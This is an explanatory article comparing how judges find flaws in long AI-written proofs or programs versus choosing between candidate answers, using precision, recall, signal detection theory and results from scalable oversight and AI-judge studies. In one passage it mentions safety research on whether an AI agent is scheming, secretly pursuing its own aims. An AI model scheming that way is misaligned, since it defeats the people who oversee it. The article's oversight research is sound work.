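# Finding flaws in long AI outputs compared with choosing between candidate answers

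## Two ways to judge an AI's work

A person or an AI model that judges an AI's work usually faces one of two tasks. In choosing, the judge sees a question with two or more candidate answers and picks one. In flaw-finding, the judge sees a single long output, such as a program, proof, research report or plan, and decides whether it is sound and, if not, where it goes wrong. Much of the evidence on whether people can supervise capable AI systems comes from experiments on choosing, but most of the work people would like to check is a single long output with no alternative to compare it with.

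Choosing between two candidate answers is very different from finding flaws in a long output. Suppose the question is what the first six even numbers add up to, and the candidate answers are 42 and 48. A judge can add 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 and pick 42. If the judge has to pick one of the two, the task is a forced choice, and a judge who can't add can still guess at random and be right half the time.

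Suppose that instead of having 48 as an alternative answer, the judge gets a two-page derivation from an AI model. Its twenty numbered steps are meant to prove a formula for the sum of the first *n* even numbers and then apply it to *n* = 6, giving 42 in the last line. The judge can confirm the 42 by adding up the six numbers, but this shows almost nothing about whether the other nineteen steps are correct. Suppose step 13 concludes that the sum is *n*² + 6. For *n* = 6, that gives the right total, 36 + 6 = 42. But the correct formula is *n*² + *n*, and the two agree only at *n* = 6. For *n* = 1, the derivation's formula gives 7, but the true total is 2.

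Real models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases into types. In one, a solution finds *x* = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*, so the final answer is correct. In another, the solution goes through some confusing steps and then gives the correct *x* = 1003 with no justification. How often this happens depends heavily on the problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of model-written solutions to maths problems, human annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Among solutions with correct final answers, they found errors in 3.5% on the easiest problem set and 51.8% on the hardest.

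With both 42 and 48 to compare, the judge could focus on where the two answers differed, since that difference had to matter. Removing the 48 leaves a single derivation with twenty steps to check. The judge also can't assume it contains an error, whereas at least one of the two competing answers had to be wrong. Guessing is also less likely to succeed, because a blind guess at one bad step among twenty is right one time in twenty.

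Choosing between candidate answers can still be hard, and the answers can be long. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of machine-learning experiment plans, typically about 1,050 words long, that were identical except for one inserted flaw in method. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Because the model sees both plans, finding the changed passage is "largely irrelevant", and the model only has to judge whether the change damages the experiment. Guessing scores 50%, or 25% under a stricter rule that gives credit only if the model picks the sound plan in both orders of presentation. The best models scored below 80% under the stricter rule.

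### One critic's report

The judge decides whether the derivation is acceptable, and a critic reports specific flaws in it. The same person or model may do both. A flaw is an error that makes the output, or a claim in it, wrong or unfit for its purpose, so a clumsy choice of symbol doesn't count. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in its collection of 888 expert-graded, model-written proofs. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, while a recoverable one needs only a minor correction or a little more justification.

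Suppose the derivation of 42 contains four flaws, at steps 4, 9, 13 and 18. A critic submits a report with objections to steps 4, 7, 9, 13 and 16. Three of the five objections point to real flaws. The other two are false alarms, because steps 7 and 16 are fine. The report also has one miss, the flaw at step 18.

Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the critic's reports that point to real flaws, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Either is easy to raise alone. A critic who objects to all twenty steps has 100% recall but 20% precision, while one who mentions only step 13 has 100% precision but 25% recall. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes this trade-off in models that review code. Longer critiques tend to do better on the paper's recall-like ratings but are also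 more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.

F1 combines the two numbers as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays close to the lower of the two. The critic who objects to everything would get 0.60 from a plain average but gets 0.33 from F1. F1 weights recall and precision equally, which may be wrong for a given use. For example, missing a flaw in a reactor controller is worse than wasting an hour of a reviewer's time.

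Computing any of these figures requires knowing where the flaws are. The most thorough record is a set of step-level labels, in which an expert marks every step as correct or incorrect. The derivation of 42 would need twenty labels, sixteen "correct" and four "incorrect". Such labels are slow to produce. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models wrote to olympiad-type problems. This took over 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution and about sixteen minutes per step.

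The counts also depend on how steps are labelled. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier mistake. If steps 14 to 20 of the derivation all depend on the bad formula at step 13, and nothing depends on steps 4 and 9, that rule raises the number of incorrect steps from four to ten, though the model made no additional mistakes. *ProcessBench* records only the first error. In this derivation that would be step 4, so a critic could get full credit for naming it without ever reaching the formula at step 13. Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates them.

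### Two traps in the terminology

Some papers use the name F1 for a different formula from the one above. *ProcessBench* uses it for the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does the same. Pandit and colleagues use the same kind of average but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion. The invented critic flagged 3 of the 4 incorrect steps (75%) and left alone 14 of the 16 correct ones (87.5%), so its Balanced F1 over steps is 0.81, while its ordinary F1 is 0.67. The scores differ because Balanced F1 counts the two false alarms as a share of the 16 correct steps, while ordinary F1 uses precision, which counts them as a share of the five steps the critic flagged.

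"False positive" is more confusing, because papers use it in opposite senses. People who look for errors usually treat a reported error as the positive result, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) follows this convention, counting a predicted error that matches a real one as a true positive. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, does too. Its false positives are a checking model's mistaken objections, such as demands for unnecessary generality. A human has to separate these from the valid objections.

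Other work treats "this is correct" as the positive result. *Hard2Verify* and *AdvancedMathBench* both define the true positive rate as accuracy on correct work, so a false positive is a flawed step or proof that the judge accepts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly defines a false positive as a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the term refers to the solution itself, when it reaches the correct final answer by flawed reasoning.

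All of these can occur with a single derivation of 42. A bug hunter would call the critic's objection to step 7 a false positive. A proof grader would use the term for a judge's decision to accept the derivation, and someone who studies final-answer scoring would use it for the derivation itself, which has the right total but the wrong formula. A paper that reports a low false positive rate may be describing a critic that seldom raises a false alarm or a judge that seldom accepts bad work, and readers can tell which only from the paper's definitions. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" avoid this ambiguity.

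### Planted and natural flaws

Many experimenters avoid the work of labelling by inserting flaws themselves. A planted flaw is an error inserted for a test, and a natural flaw is one the AI made by itself. Suppose a researcher wrote the bad formula into step 13 and the model made the other three errors. The critic then found the one planted flaw and two of the three natural ones.

McAleese and colleagues used both inserted and natural bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug as if they had caught it in review, and check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A separate set contained bugs that the model had produced unaided. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but they don't follow the pattern of a model's own mistakes. The natural bugs were typically easier to catch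 because a human rater had already noticed each one. Pandit and colleagues chose not to insert errors because inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make.

Planting flaws can also make a critic's precision look too low. If the researcher's record lists only the flaw in step 13, the hypothetical critic scores a recall of 1 out of 1 and an apparent precision of 1 out of 5. Its correct objections to steps 4 and 9 look like false alarms because those flaws aren't in the record. Recall on planted flaws is therefore easy to measure, but measuring precision still requires someone competent to check every objection that doesn't match the record.

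### Why oversight experiments used answer options

This difference comes up most directly in scalable oversight, the study of how people can reliably supervise AI systems that may outperform them. Its experiments are awkward to set up because the experimenter must know the answer but the judge must not.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI model is more capable at a task than the ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts grade the result at the end. In a first experiment, the team used multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key instead of expert grading. Some questions came from specialised exams and others from a reading test on 5,000-word stories, with five minutes per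 question. Participants who could chat with an AI assistant got 75% of the exam questions right, compared with 57% without it. The team described the setting as "relatively unrealistic".

An answer key measures whether the judge chose the right option, which a judge can do in several ways. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and found that assisted participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises the score on a multiple-choice test without requiring participants to detect bad reasoning.

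Choosing between candidate answers also appealed to researchers because it could be tested at scale. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested several oversight methods on nine tasks with 128 questions each. One method was debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Where a source offered more than two options, they kept the correct answer and one random wrong one. They used answer keys instead of experts and, to save money and time, weaker AI models instead of human judges. The study took about five million model calls. The contractors who wrote code critiques for McAleese and colleagues needed a median of about fifty minutes per example. At that pace, a single human pass over the study's 1,152 questions would take 960 hours.

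Another advantage of comparison is that the experimenter doesn't need a complete list of flaws. In *Tampered ML*, the original plan may have faults, but the label is correct as long as the tampered version is worse. A flaw-finding test that measures false alarms requires more knowledge of the flaws in the rest of the document.

A less demanding alternative to full flaw-finding is to ask the judge only whether a single output is correct. Elasky and colleagues did this with proposed answers to coding problems and logic puzzles. As with choosing between two answers, a judge can be right by guessing. The strongest coding model in the study solved about 74% of the problems, so a judge who approved all its answers would be right roughly 74% of the time. The team therefore scored judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

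Verdicts can also be right for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that because error labels for long reasoning are so expensive, oversight research has mostly tested whether judges reach the correct yes or no, and far less often whether they identify the actual problem. Kong and colleagues measured how often eleven model configurations rejected invalid proofs. When they counted only the rejections whose stated reasons agreed with the experts' analysis, the average rate fell by 12.3 percentage points. They had already removed true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their problem set, because a model can guess the answers.

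Experts can usually agree on what is wrong with a proof or a program, but this isn't true of some other work that people hope to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers safety research in which a judge has to decide, for instance, how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Splitting the research into smaller questions helps only if people can judge those questions more accurately than the whole, and human experts are likely to keep disagreeing on some of them. The disputed questions have no answer key, so step-level labels for them would record one expert's opinion.

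## A worked model: one flaw among 200 steps

Suppose an AI model writes a 200-step proof with exactly one flaw, which is equally likely to be at any step. A critic checks the steps one at a time. Assume for now that every check is perfect, so the critic always recognises the flawed step and never objects to a sound one. The flaw may turn up at the first check, the last or anywhere in between, so for *n* steps the average number of checks needed to find it is

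$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

For 200 steps this comes to 100.5 checks. Starting at the end or jumping around wouldn't lower that number, because the critic has no information about where the flaw is.

Certifying a clean proof takes longer because the critic can stop after finding a flaw but must check all 200 steps if there is none. At the *Hard2Verify* annotators' pace of about sixteen minutes per step, finding the flaw would take 27 hours on average, and certifying a clean proof would take 53.

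Psychologists use the same reasoning for visual search, in which people look for a target in a display. If they examine items one by one and stop when they find the target, each extra item should add twice as much time when there is no target as when there is one. *Comparing Visual Search Efficiency Across Different Facial Characteristics* describes tests in which people looked for a face that differed from the others. In every test, the number of faces affected search time more when all the faces were the same.

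Real critics often read only part of an output, and they miss some flaws in the parts they do read. If a critic reads *b* of the *n* steps and recognises a flawed step with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{flaw found}) = p \times \frac{b}{n}$$

If a reviewer reads 50 of the 200 steps and has an 80% chance of spotting the flaw when they read the step containing it, their chance of finding it is 0.8 × 50/200, or 20%. Reading all 200 steps raises that chance to 80%.

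Finding no flaw is also more reassuring when the critic has read more of the proof. Suppose 50 of 100 such proofs have a flaw. The critic who reads 50 steps of each proof catches 10 of the flawed proofs, so the other 40 pass along with the 50 clean ones. A proof that passes therefore has a 40/90, or 44%, chance of being flawed. If the critic reads all 200 steps, 10 flawed proofs and 50 clean ones pass, and the chance falls to 17%. *Theorist Toolbox* makes the same point about AI checkers of economic theory: a checker that fails to break a claim "does not certify it".

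### False alarms over many steps

So far the critic has never objected to a sound step. Suppose instead that each sound step has a small chance *f* of raising a false alarm. A clean output passes only if all *n* steps pass, so

$$P(\text{clean output wrongly flagged}) = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

A critic who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps (*f* = 1%) will wrongly flag 18% of clean 20-step outputs. For 200 steps, 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134, so the critic will wrongly flag about 87% of clean outputs. Clean 200-step outputs will average two false alarms each.

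To wrongly flag only 5% of clean 200-step outputs, the critic needs a much lower rate per step:

$$f = 1 - 0.95^{1/200} \approx 0.000256$$

This is one false alarm in about 3,900 sound steps. For a one-step output, one in 20 would be enough.

### Noisy impressions of each step

The formulas treat *p* and *f* as separate numbers, but a critic can trade one for the other by being more or less willing to object. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, describes this trade-off. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) introduces the theory with two weights of 20 and 18 grams. Someone who lifts one in each hand will usually feel that the 20-gram weight is heavier, but random noise in the nervous system will occasionally make the lighter one feel heavier, so the person isn't guessing when they choose it.

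For a proof, suppose that each step gives the critic an impression of wrongness, which can be written as a number. Impressions of sound steps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The flawed step's impression has the same spread but a higher mean, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). In general,

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{flawed}} - \mu_{\text{sound}}}{\sigma}$$

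where the two *μ*s are the means and *σ* is the shared standard deviation. The examples below use *d′* = 2, so a flawed step seems two standard deviations more wrong than a sound one on average.

The critic objects when an impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Wixted illustrates its effect with two hypothetical people, both with *d′* = 2, who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One sets the criterion midway between the two means, recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other sets it one standard deviation lower and gets 98% and 50%. The second person's average accuracy is lower, at 74%, but their memory is equally good.

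To compare outputs of different lengths fairly, the rate of false alarms per output has to stay the same. Take 5%, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For a one-step output, 5% of sound impressions exceed 1.645, so that is the criterion. The critic catches a flaw with probability

$$\Phi(2 - 1.645) = \Phi(0.355) \approx 64\%$$

For the 200-step output, only 0.0256% of sound impressions may exceed the criterion, which raises it to 3.474. The chance that the critic objects to the flawed step is now

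$$\Phi(2 - 3.474) = \Phi(-1.474) \approx 7\%$$

The critic judges each step as accurately as before, but any of the 200 sound steps can look bad by chance. The strongest impression of a flaw among them averages about 2.75, well above the flawed step's average of 2. The critic objects to at least one step in about 12% of flawed proofs, but in about 40% of those it objects only to sound steps.

The critic could object more freely. Landy, in a handbook chapter also titled *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion for a given balance of probabilities and costs. Applied to a single step, it is

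$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} + \ln\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

With one flaw among 200 steps, the odds that a given step is sound are 199 to 1. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula gives a criterion of 3.65, and the critic catches only 5% of flaws. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the criterion drops to 1.34. The critic then catches 74% of flaws but also raises about 18 false alarms per proof, so its precision is only about 4%. Low precision is a common difficulty when flaws are rare. Landy also cites evidence that people set their criterion badly when targets are rare.

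### Experiments on visual search

This loss of accuracy also appears in experiments with people. Swensson and Judy (1981), in *Detection of noisy visual targets*, showed observers grainy images made to resemble medical scans. Half contained a dark spot at one of eight positions on a ring. When five observers knew the one position where a spot could appear, their detectability score, a measure closely related to *d′*, averaged 1.65. It fell to 1.18 with two possible positions, 1.00 with four and 0.79 with eight. The observers had no time limit, so rushing didn't cause the drop.

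Swensson and Judy's model assumes that observers decide from their single most extreme impression, however many positions there are. From observers' scores when the spot's position was known, it predicted a score of 0.82 for eight positions, close to the observed 0.79. It was less accurate about location, predicting that observers would pick the right position out of eight about 60% of the time, when they did so 53% of the time.

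People also seem to miss more targets in a larger search area without raising more false alarms. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, participants reported whether a target was present in areas of different sizes. They found 36% of the targets at the standard size and fewer as the area grew, while their rate of false alarms didn't change detectably. This supports the comparison above, which held false alarms per output constant and let recall fall.

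Some older theories assume that noise alone never makes a non-target look like a target. *The psychophysics of visual search* compared a theory of this kind with three versions of signal detection theory, using experiments that varied the number of items, the number of targets and how much the targets stood out. Almost all the results fitted signal detection theory and contradicted the older theory. But the experiments used simple images, which don't allow the kind of reasoning a mathematician can apply to a suspicious step. The results support the model's account of noisy search but don't show what *d′* is for errors in proofs.

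### Choosing between two outputs

Now suppose a judge sees two outputs and knows that one has a flaw at a particular step, say step 57. The judge compares the two impressions of step 57 and rejects the output that seems worse. The difference between the impressions has mean *d′* and standard deviation √2, because both contribute noise. The judge is right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.414) \approx 92\%$$

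A forced choice has the advantage of needing no criterion, since the judge only has to decide which impression is stronger. Wixted recommends the format to researchers who want to measure performance without correcting for a person's tendency to say yes.

The task is much harder if the flaw could be at any of the 200 steps in either output. Suppose the judge rejects whichever output contains the step that seems most wrong. Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, calculated how often this rule succeeds when people choose which of two displays contains a target. For *d′* = 2, the calculated success rate is 92.1% with one item per display, 73.3% with 16 and 68.8% with 31.

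The same calculation can be done for 200 steps in two parts. The two outputs have 400 steps in total, 399 of them sound. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the probability that one signal is the strongest of *M* impressions:

$$P_M = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

Here *φ* is the height of the normal curve. For each value the flawed step's impression might take, the integral adds the chance that all the others are lower. For *M* = 400 and *d′* = 2, it comes to about 18.3%.

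In the other 81.7% of cases, the strongest impression comes from a sound step. That step is equally likely to be any of the 399 sound ones, and 199 of them are in the flawed output. The judge is therefore right with probability

$$0.183 + 0.817 \times \frac{199}{399} \approx 59\%$$

The judge's accuracy is nine percentage points above the 50% it would get by guessing. In more than two-thirds of its correct choices, the judge was right by accident because a sound step looked bad in the flawed output.

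The best rule would instead weigh all the impressions together, but Swensson and Judy cite earlier work in which relying on the most extreme impression came very close to the best possible performance in detecting a target.

The judge who was right 92% of the time had two advantages, a second output for comparison and knowledge of where to look. To separate them, we can look at a judge who sees one output, with an even chance that it is flawed, and must accept or reject it. If the judge knows which step is in doubt, the best criterion is midway between the two means, and the judge is right Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. If the flaw could be at any of 200 steps, the best criterion is about 2.85. The judge then accepts 65% of the clean outputs and rejects 48% of the flawed ones, and so is right 56% of the time.

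| How often the judge is right (*d′* = 2) | Suspect step known | Flaw at any of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One output to accept or reject | 84% | 56% |
| Two outputs, one of them flawed | 92% | 59% |

A second output adds 8 points when the judge knows which step is suspect and about 3 when the judge doesn't. Knowing which step is suspect adds 28 points with one output and 33 with two. Under these assumptions, choosing between outputs is easier than finding a flaw mostly because the judge knows where to look.

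Some comparisons give the judge this knowledge, as the near-identical pairs in *Tampered ML* did. But two proofs that prove the same theorem in different ways have no matching steps, so a judge comparing them still has to search both.

### Dependent errors and repeated readings

The figures depend on three assumptions, each of which can fail: impressions of different steps are independent, the output has at most one flaw, and a flaw would be equally visible at every step.

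False alarms often come in groups. Kong and colleagues found that some AI judges reject valid proofs because they interpret a definition or convention differently from the proof. In one example, the judge expected a proof to build the Borel sets, a standard family of sets in analysis, from open intervals. The proof used closed intervals, which give the same family. A critic with that misunderstanding might object every time the construction appears. Suppose the 200 steps fall into 20 groups of ten, and for each group the critic has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging all ten steps and otherwise flags none. Clean outputs still get two false alarms on average, but the share of them wrongly flagged falls from 87% to 18%.

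Independence matters even more for repeated readings. Suppose a critic reads the 200-step output eight times, with independent noise each time. Averaging the eight impressions of each step multiplies *d′* by √8, from 2 to 5.66. With false alarms still at 5% per output, the critic catches about 99% of flaws instead of 7%. This requires 1,600 step readings.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses a different rule to combine repeated runs of an AI checker, accepting a proof only if every run accepts it. An extra run can add objections but not remove them, so recall tends to rise with the number of runs and precision tends to fall. In the worked example, eight independent runs under this rule would raise recall from 7% to 44% and the share of clean outputs wrongly flagged from 5% to 34%.

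In practice, a critic who misreads a step once is likely to misread it again, so neither method gains as much. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma that is accepted by both the model proposing a result and the model checking it. More readings by the same checker would not reliably expose the flaw. The paper also warns about numerical checks run with only one random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws, because a claim might pass only with that seed.

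### How visible the flaw is

Length matters much less when a flaw is obvious. At *d′* = 4.5, a critic with the same 5% false-alarm rate catches about 85% of flaws in a 200-step output, and a judge comparing two such outputs without knowing where to look is right about 96% of the time. For recall at 200 steps to match the 64% of the one-step case, *d′* has to rise from 2 to 3.83.

Some flaws are hard to see because they combine features that are each harmless alone. For example, many steps in a proof might divide by a quantity, and many others might mention a quantity that may be zero, but the flaw is the one step that divides by a quantity that may be zero. Eckstein and colleagues modelled searches like this, in which every other item shares one of the target's two features. If people add up noisy impressions of both features, *d′* falls by a factor of √2. In the 200-step example, it would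 fall from 2 to 1.41, and the critic would catch about 2% of flaws instead of 7%.

The critic in the model also knows what kind of flaw to look for. In *Comparing integration rules in visual search*, the strongest-impression rule predicted people's performance well when they searched for a line tilted in a known direction among vertical ones. When the line could tilt either way and they had to identify the direction, extra lines hurt performance much more than the rule predicted. Extra steps may likewise hurt a critic's performance more than the worked example suggests if the critic doesn't know whether to expect a sign error, a missing condition or a misquoted theorem.

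A step can also be harder to judge when it depends on earlier parts of the text. If step 150 uses a definition from step 3 and a result from step 90, the critic has to find and remember both. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tries to prevent this by having a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The checker examines one module at a time and assumes that the results the module relies on are correct. If the modules stay short and depend on few others, the text needed for each check doesn't grow with the proof. The number of checks still grows, and so does the number of chances for a false alarm. Rewriting can also introduce discrepancies, so the method includes an optional pass in which a model compares the new version with the original and repairs it.

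### Many flaws

An output with more flaws is easier to reject. If four flaws are scattered at random among 200 steps, a perfect critic reading in order needs 201/5, or about 40, checks on average to reach the first. A noisy critic that catches each flaw with probability 7% catches at least one about 25% of the time.

A critic with 80% recall per flaw will almost certainly find at least one of the four flaws, but will find all four only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Even a perfect critic has to keep reading to the end after finding the fourth flaw if it doesn't know how many there are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* therefore reports how often its checker finds every known error in a proof, separately from the share of errors it finds overall.

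The assumption of a single flaw can be plausible. The same paper introduces a test set of 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors, about one each. The papers may contain other errors, because the set counts only those that their authors later disclosed.

### Traces further down

An error at one step often makes later steps wrong too. Suppose the flaw affects ten steps, including the one where it starts, and all ten are equally easy to spot. With the same 7% chance per step as before, the critic objects to at least one of them about 52% of the time, but the chance that it objects to the step where the flaw starts is still 7%. The later errors help the critic reject the output, but they may point to the wrong place for a repair.

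*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes this difficulty in a mathematician's work with an AI system. Incorrect intermediate results went unnoticed into later work, and the contradiction appeared far from its cause. The worst episodes happened when someone had put off a check. One of the most useful questions was which independently known quantity a result had been checked against.

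A check of this kind can replace a lot of reading. In the twenty-step derivation of 42, trying *n* = 1 exposes the wrong formula at once. If a critic can test any intermediate result in a 200-step proof this way, and the error carries through to every later result, the critic can test the middle result to see which half contains the source of the error. Repeating this on the half that contains it finds the source in at most eight tests. Some forms of debate between AI models narrow down an argument in a similar way.

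### Omissions

The model works worst when the flaw is something the output leaves out. Suppose a proof must cover three cases and covers only two. All 200 steps may be correct, so a critic could check each one perfectly and find nothing wrong. To notice the missing case, the critic has to know what a complete proof would contain and compare the output with that.

The critic then searches a list of requirements. If the list has 50 items and one is unmet, the same arithmetic applies with *n* = 50. At *d′* = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5% per output, the critic catches the omission about 14% of the time. It can do this only if the missing item is on the list, and an output doesn't come with a list of what it should have included.

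Omissions also lead to false alarms, because sound proofs deliberately leave out a lot. Kong and colleagues list over-strictness as one of two main reasons AI judges reject valid proofs. In their example, the judge rejected a sound argument about stability because it used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. To catch the missing third case without raising such false alarms, a critic has to distinguish omissions a competent reader could fill in from those they couldn't.

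## Answers and proofs compared side by side

In the worked model, a second output helped the judge mostly by showing where to look. The judge also didn't have to set a criterion. But comparing candidates can't reveal a mistake they all make.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of AI judges, used pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. It had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Pairing a right response with a wrong one gave 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. As under the stricter rule in *Tampered ML*, a judge earned no credit if its choice changed when the answers were swapped, so random guessing would score 25%.

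With the better of two prompts, GPT-4o scored 57%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 81%. These models are now old. The study also tested whether choosing is easier than solving. Overall, four models were about as good at picking the right response as at answering the questions. Choosing was easier in maths, where GPT-4o picked the right response 75% of the time and solved 59% of the problems. But in coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems and picked the right program only 64% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the rule that a judge had to pick the right program in both orders of presentation.

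### Grading proofs one at a time

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) studies both tasks with mathematical proofs. To judge a single proof, a model reads the problem and the proof, writes an analysis, and ends with either a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of 7. Verdicts vary from run to run, so the team repeated each judgement and took a majority vote or an average.

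The results depended heavily on how strict the prompt was. The team gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 429 competition proofs that experts had graded. With a prompt that allowed small, easily fixed errors, the majority verdict from five votes was right 89% of the time. The model accepted 79% of the correct proofs, and 74% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt that required every step to be rigorously justified, 95% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model accepted only 26% of the correct ones.

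A prompt that works well on one set of proofs can work badly on another. On a set of 204 proofs with a smaller share of correct ones, the model given the more lenient prompt accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but more than half of the proofs it accepted were wrong.

A forced choice avoids this problem. Suppose a harsh grader scores two proofs 2 and 4 out of 7, and a generous grader scores them 5 and 7. They disagree about whether the second proof is acceptable, but both would choose it over the first.

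### Tournaments among proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues tested a selection procedure called GenSelect, in which a model reads a problem with two or more candidate proofs, analyses them and names the best. With many candidates, the team ran a tournament of pairs. In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out, so choosing among *n* proofs takes *n* − 1 comparisons. In a full tournament, the model compares all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of proofs, and the one with the most wins is chosen.

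Single-proof grading can also choose between candidates if the model grades each proof several times and the one with the highest average score wins. The choice improved with more judgements per proof up to about 32, then stopped improving. The team also proposed a hybrid, in which a knockout tournament eliminates some of the proofs and repeated single-proof grading picks the winner from the rest.

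| Procedure | Judging calls for 16 proofs | Judging calls for 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 255 |
| Every pair compared | 120 | 32,640 |
| Each proof graded 32 times | 512 | 8,192 |
| Knockout down to 16, then 32 gradings each | 512 | 752 |

If each proof is graded 32 times, comparing every pair takes fewer calls than grading when there are fewer than 65 candidates. The calls don't all use the same amount of compute, since a comparison involves reading two proofs. On the 429 competition proofs, a single judgement by GPT-OSS-120B with the more forgiving prompt averaged 12,650 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write. At that rate, grading 16 proofs 32 times each would take about 6.5 million tokens.

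Earlier teams had disagreed about which method chose better proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues compared full tournaments with 32 gradings per proof, using two models and two problem sets, and found no consistent winner. One set had 60 problems with 8 proofs each, and the other had 29 with 16 each. In the smaller set, one problem changes the score by 3.4 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. There is even less evidence for the hybrid on proofs. The team tried it on one hard olympiad problem with 256 candidates, where it selected a correct proof half the time and a baseline without the extra computation never did.

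Comparing critiques can also help. When GPT-OSS-120B judged a flawed proof several times, at least one of its judgements often identified the mistake, so the team had the model read its own judgements and choose the best one. On the 204-proof set, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 46% to 54%, though the model accepted only 91% of the correct proofs, down from 99%.

### The same judges in both formats

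The evidence favouring comparison is clearer for code. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write 16 programs for each problem and then pick their own best attempt. In one format, the model scored each program separately from 1 to 10. In the other, it saw two programs at once and scored both on the same scale, with wide wins counting for more than narrow ones. After every program had been in some comparisons, later rounds paired programs with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

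On a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B's chosen program was correct 66% of the time with separate scores and 73% with comparisons. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 real bug reports from Python projects, with eight proposed fixes for each, the chosen fix worked 28% of the time with separate scores and 33% with comparisons. Taking the first fix worked 26% of the time. Comparisons still did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem, including those that wrote the programs, a smaller model averaged about 33% with separate scores and 45% with comparisons.

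One of the team's examples shows why separate scores failed. The model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score, although only 4 were correct, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. Comparing the programs drew the model's attention to speed, which it had overlooked when it read the slow program alone, and it chose a program with a faster algorithm. The team selected this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often comparison helps in this way.

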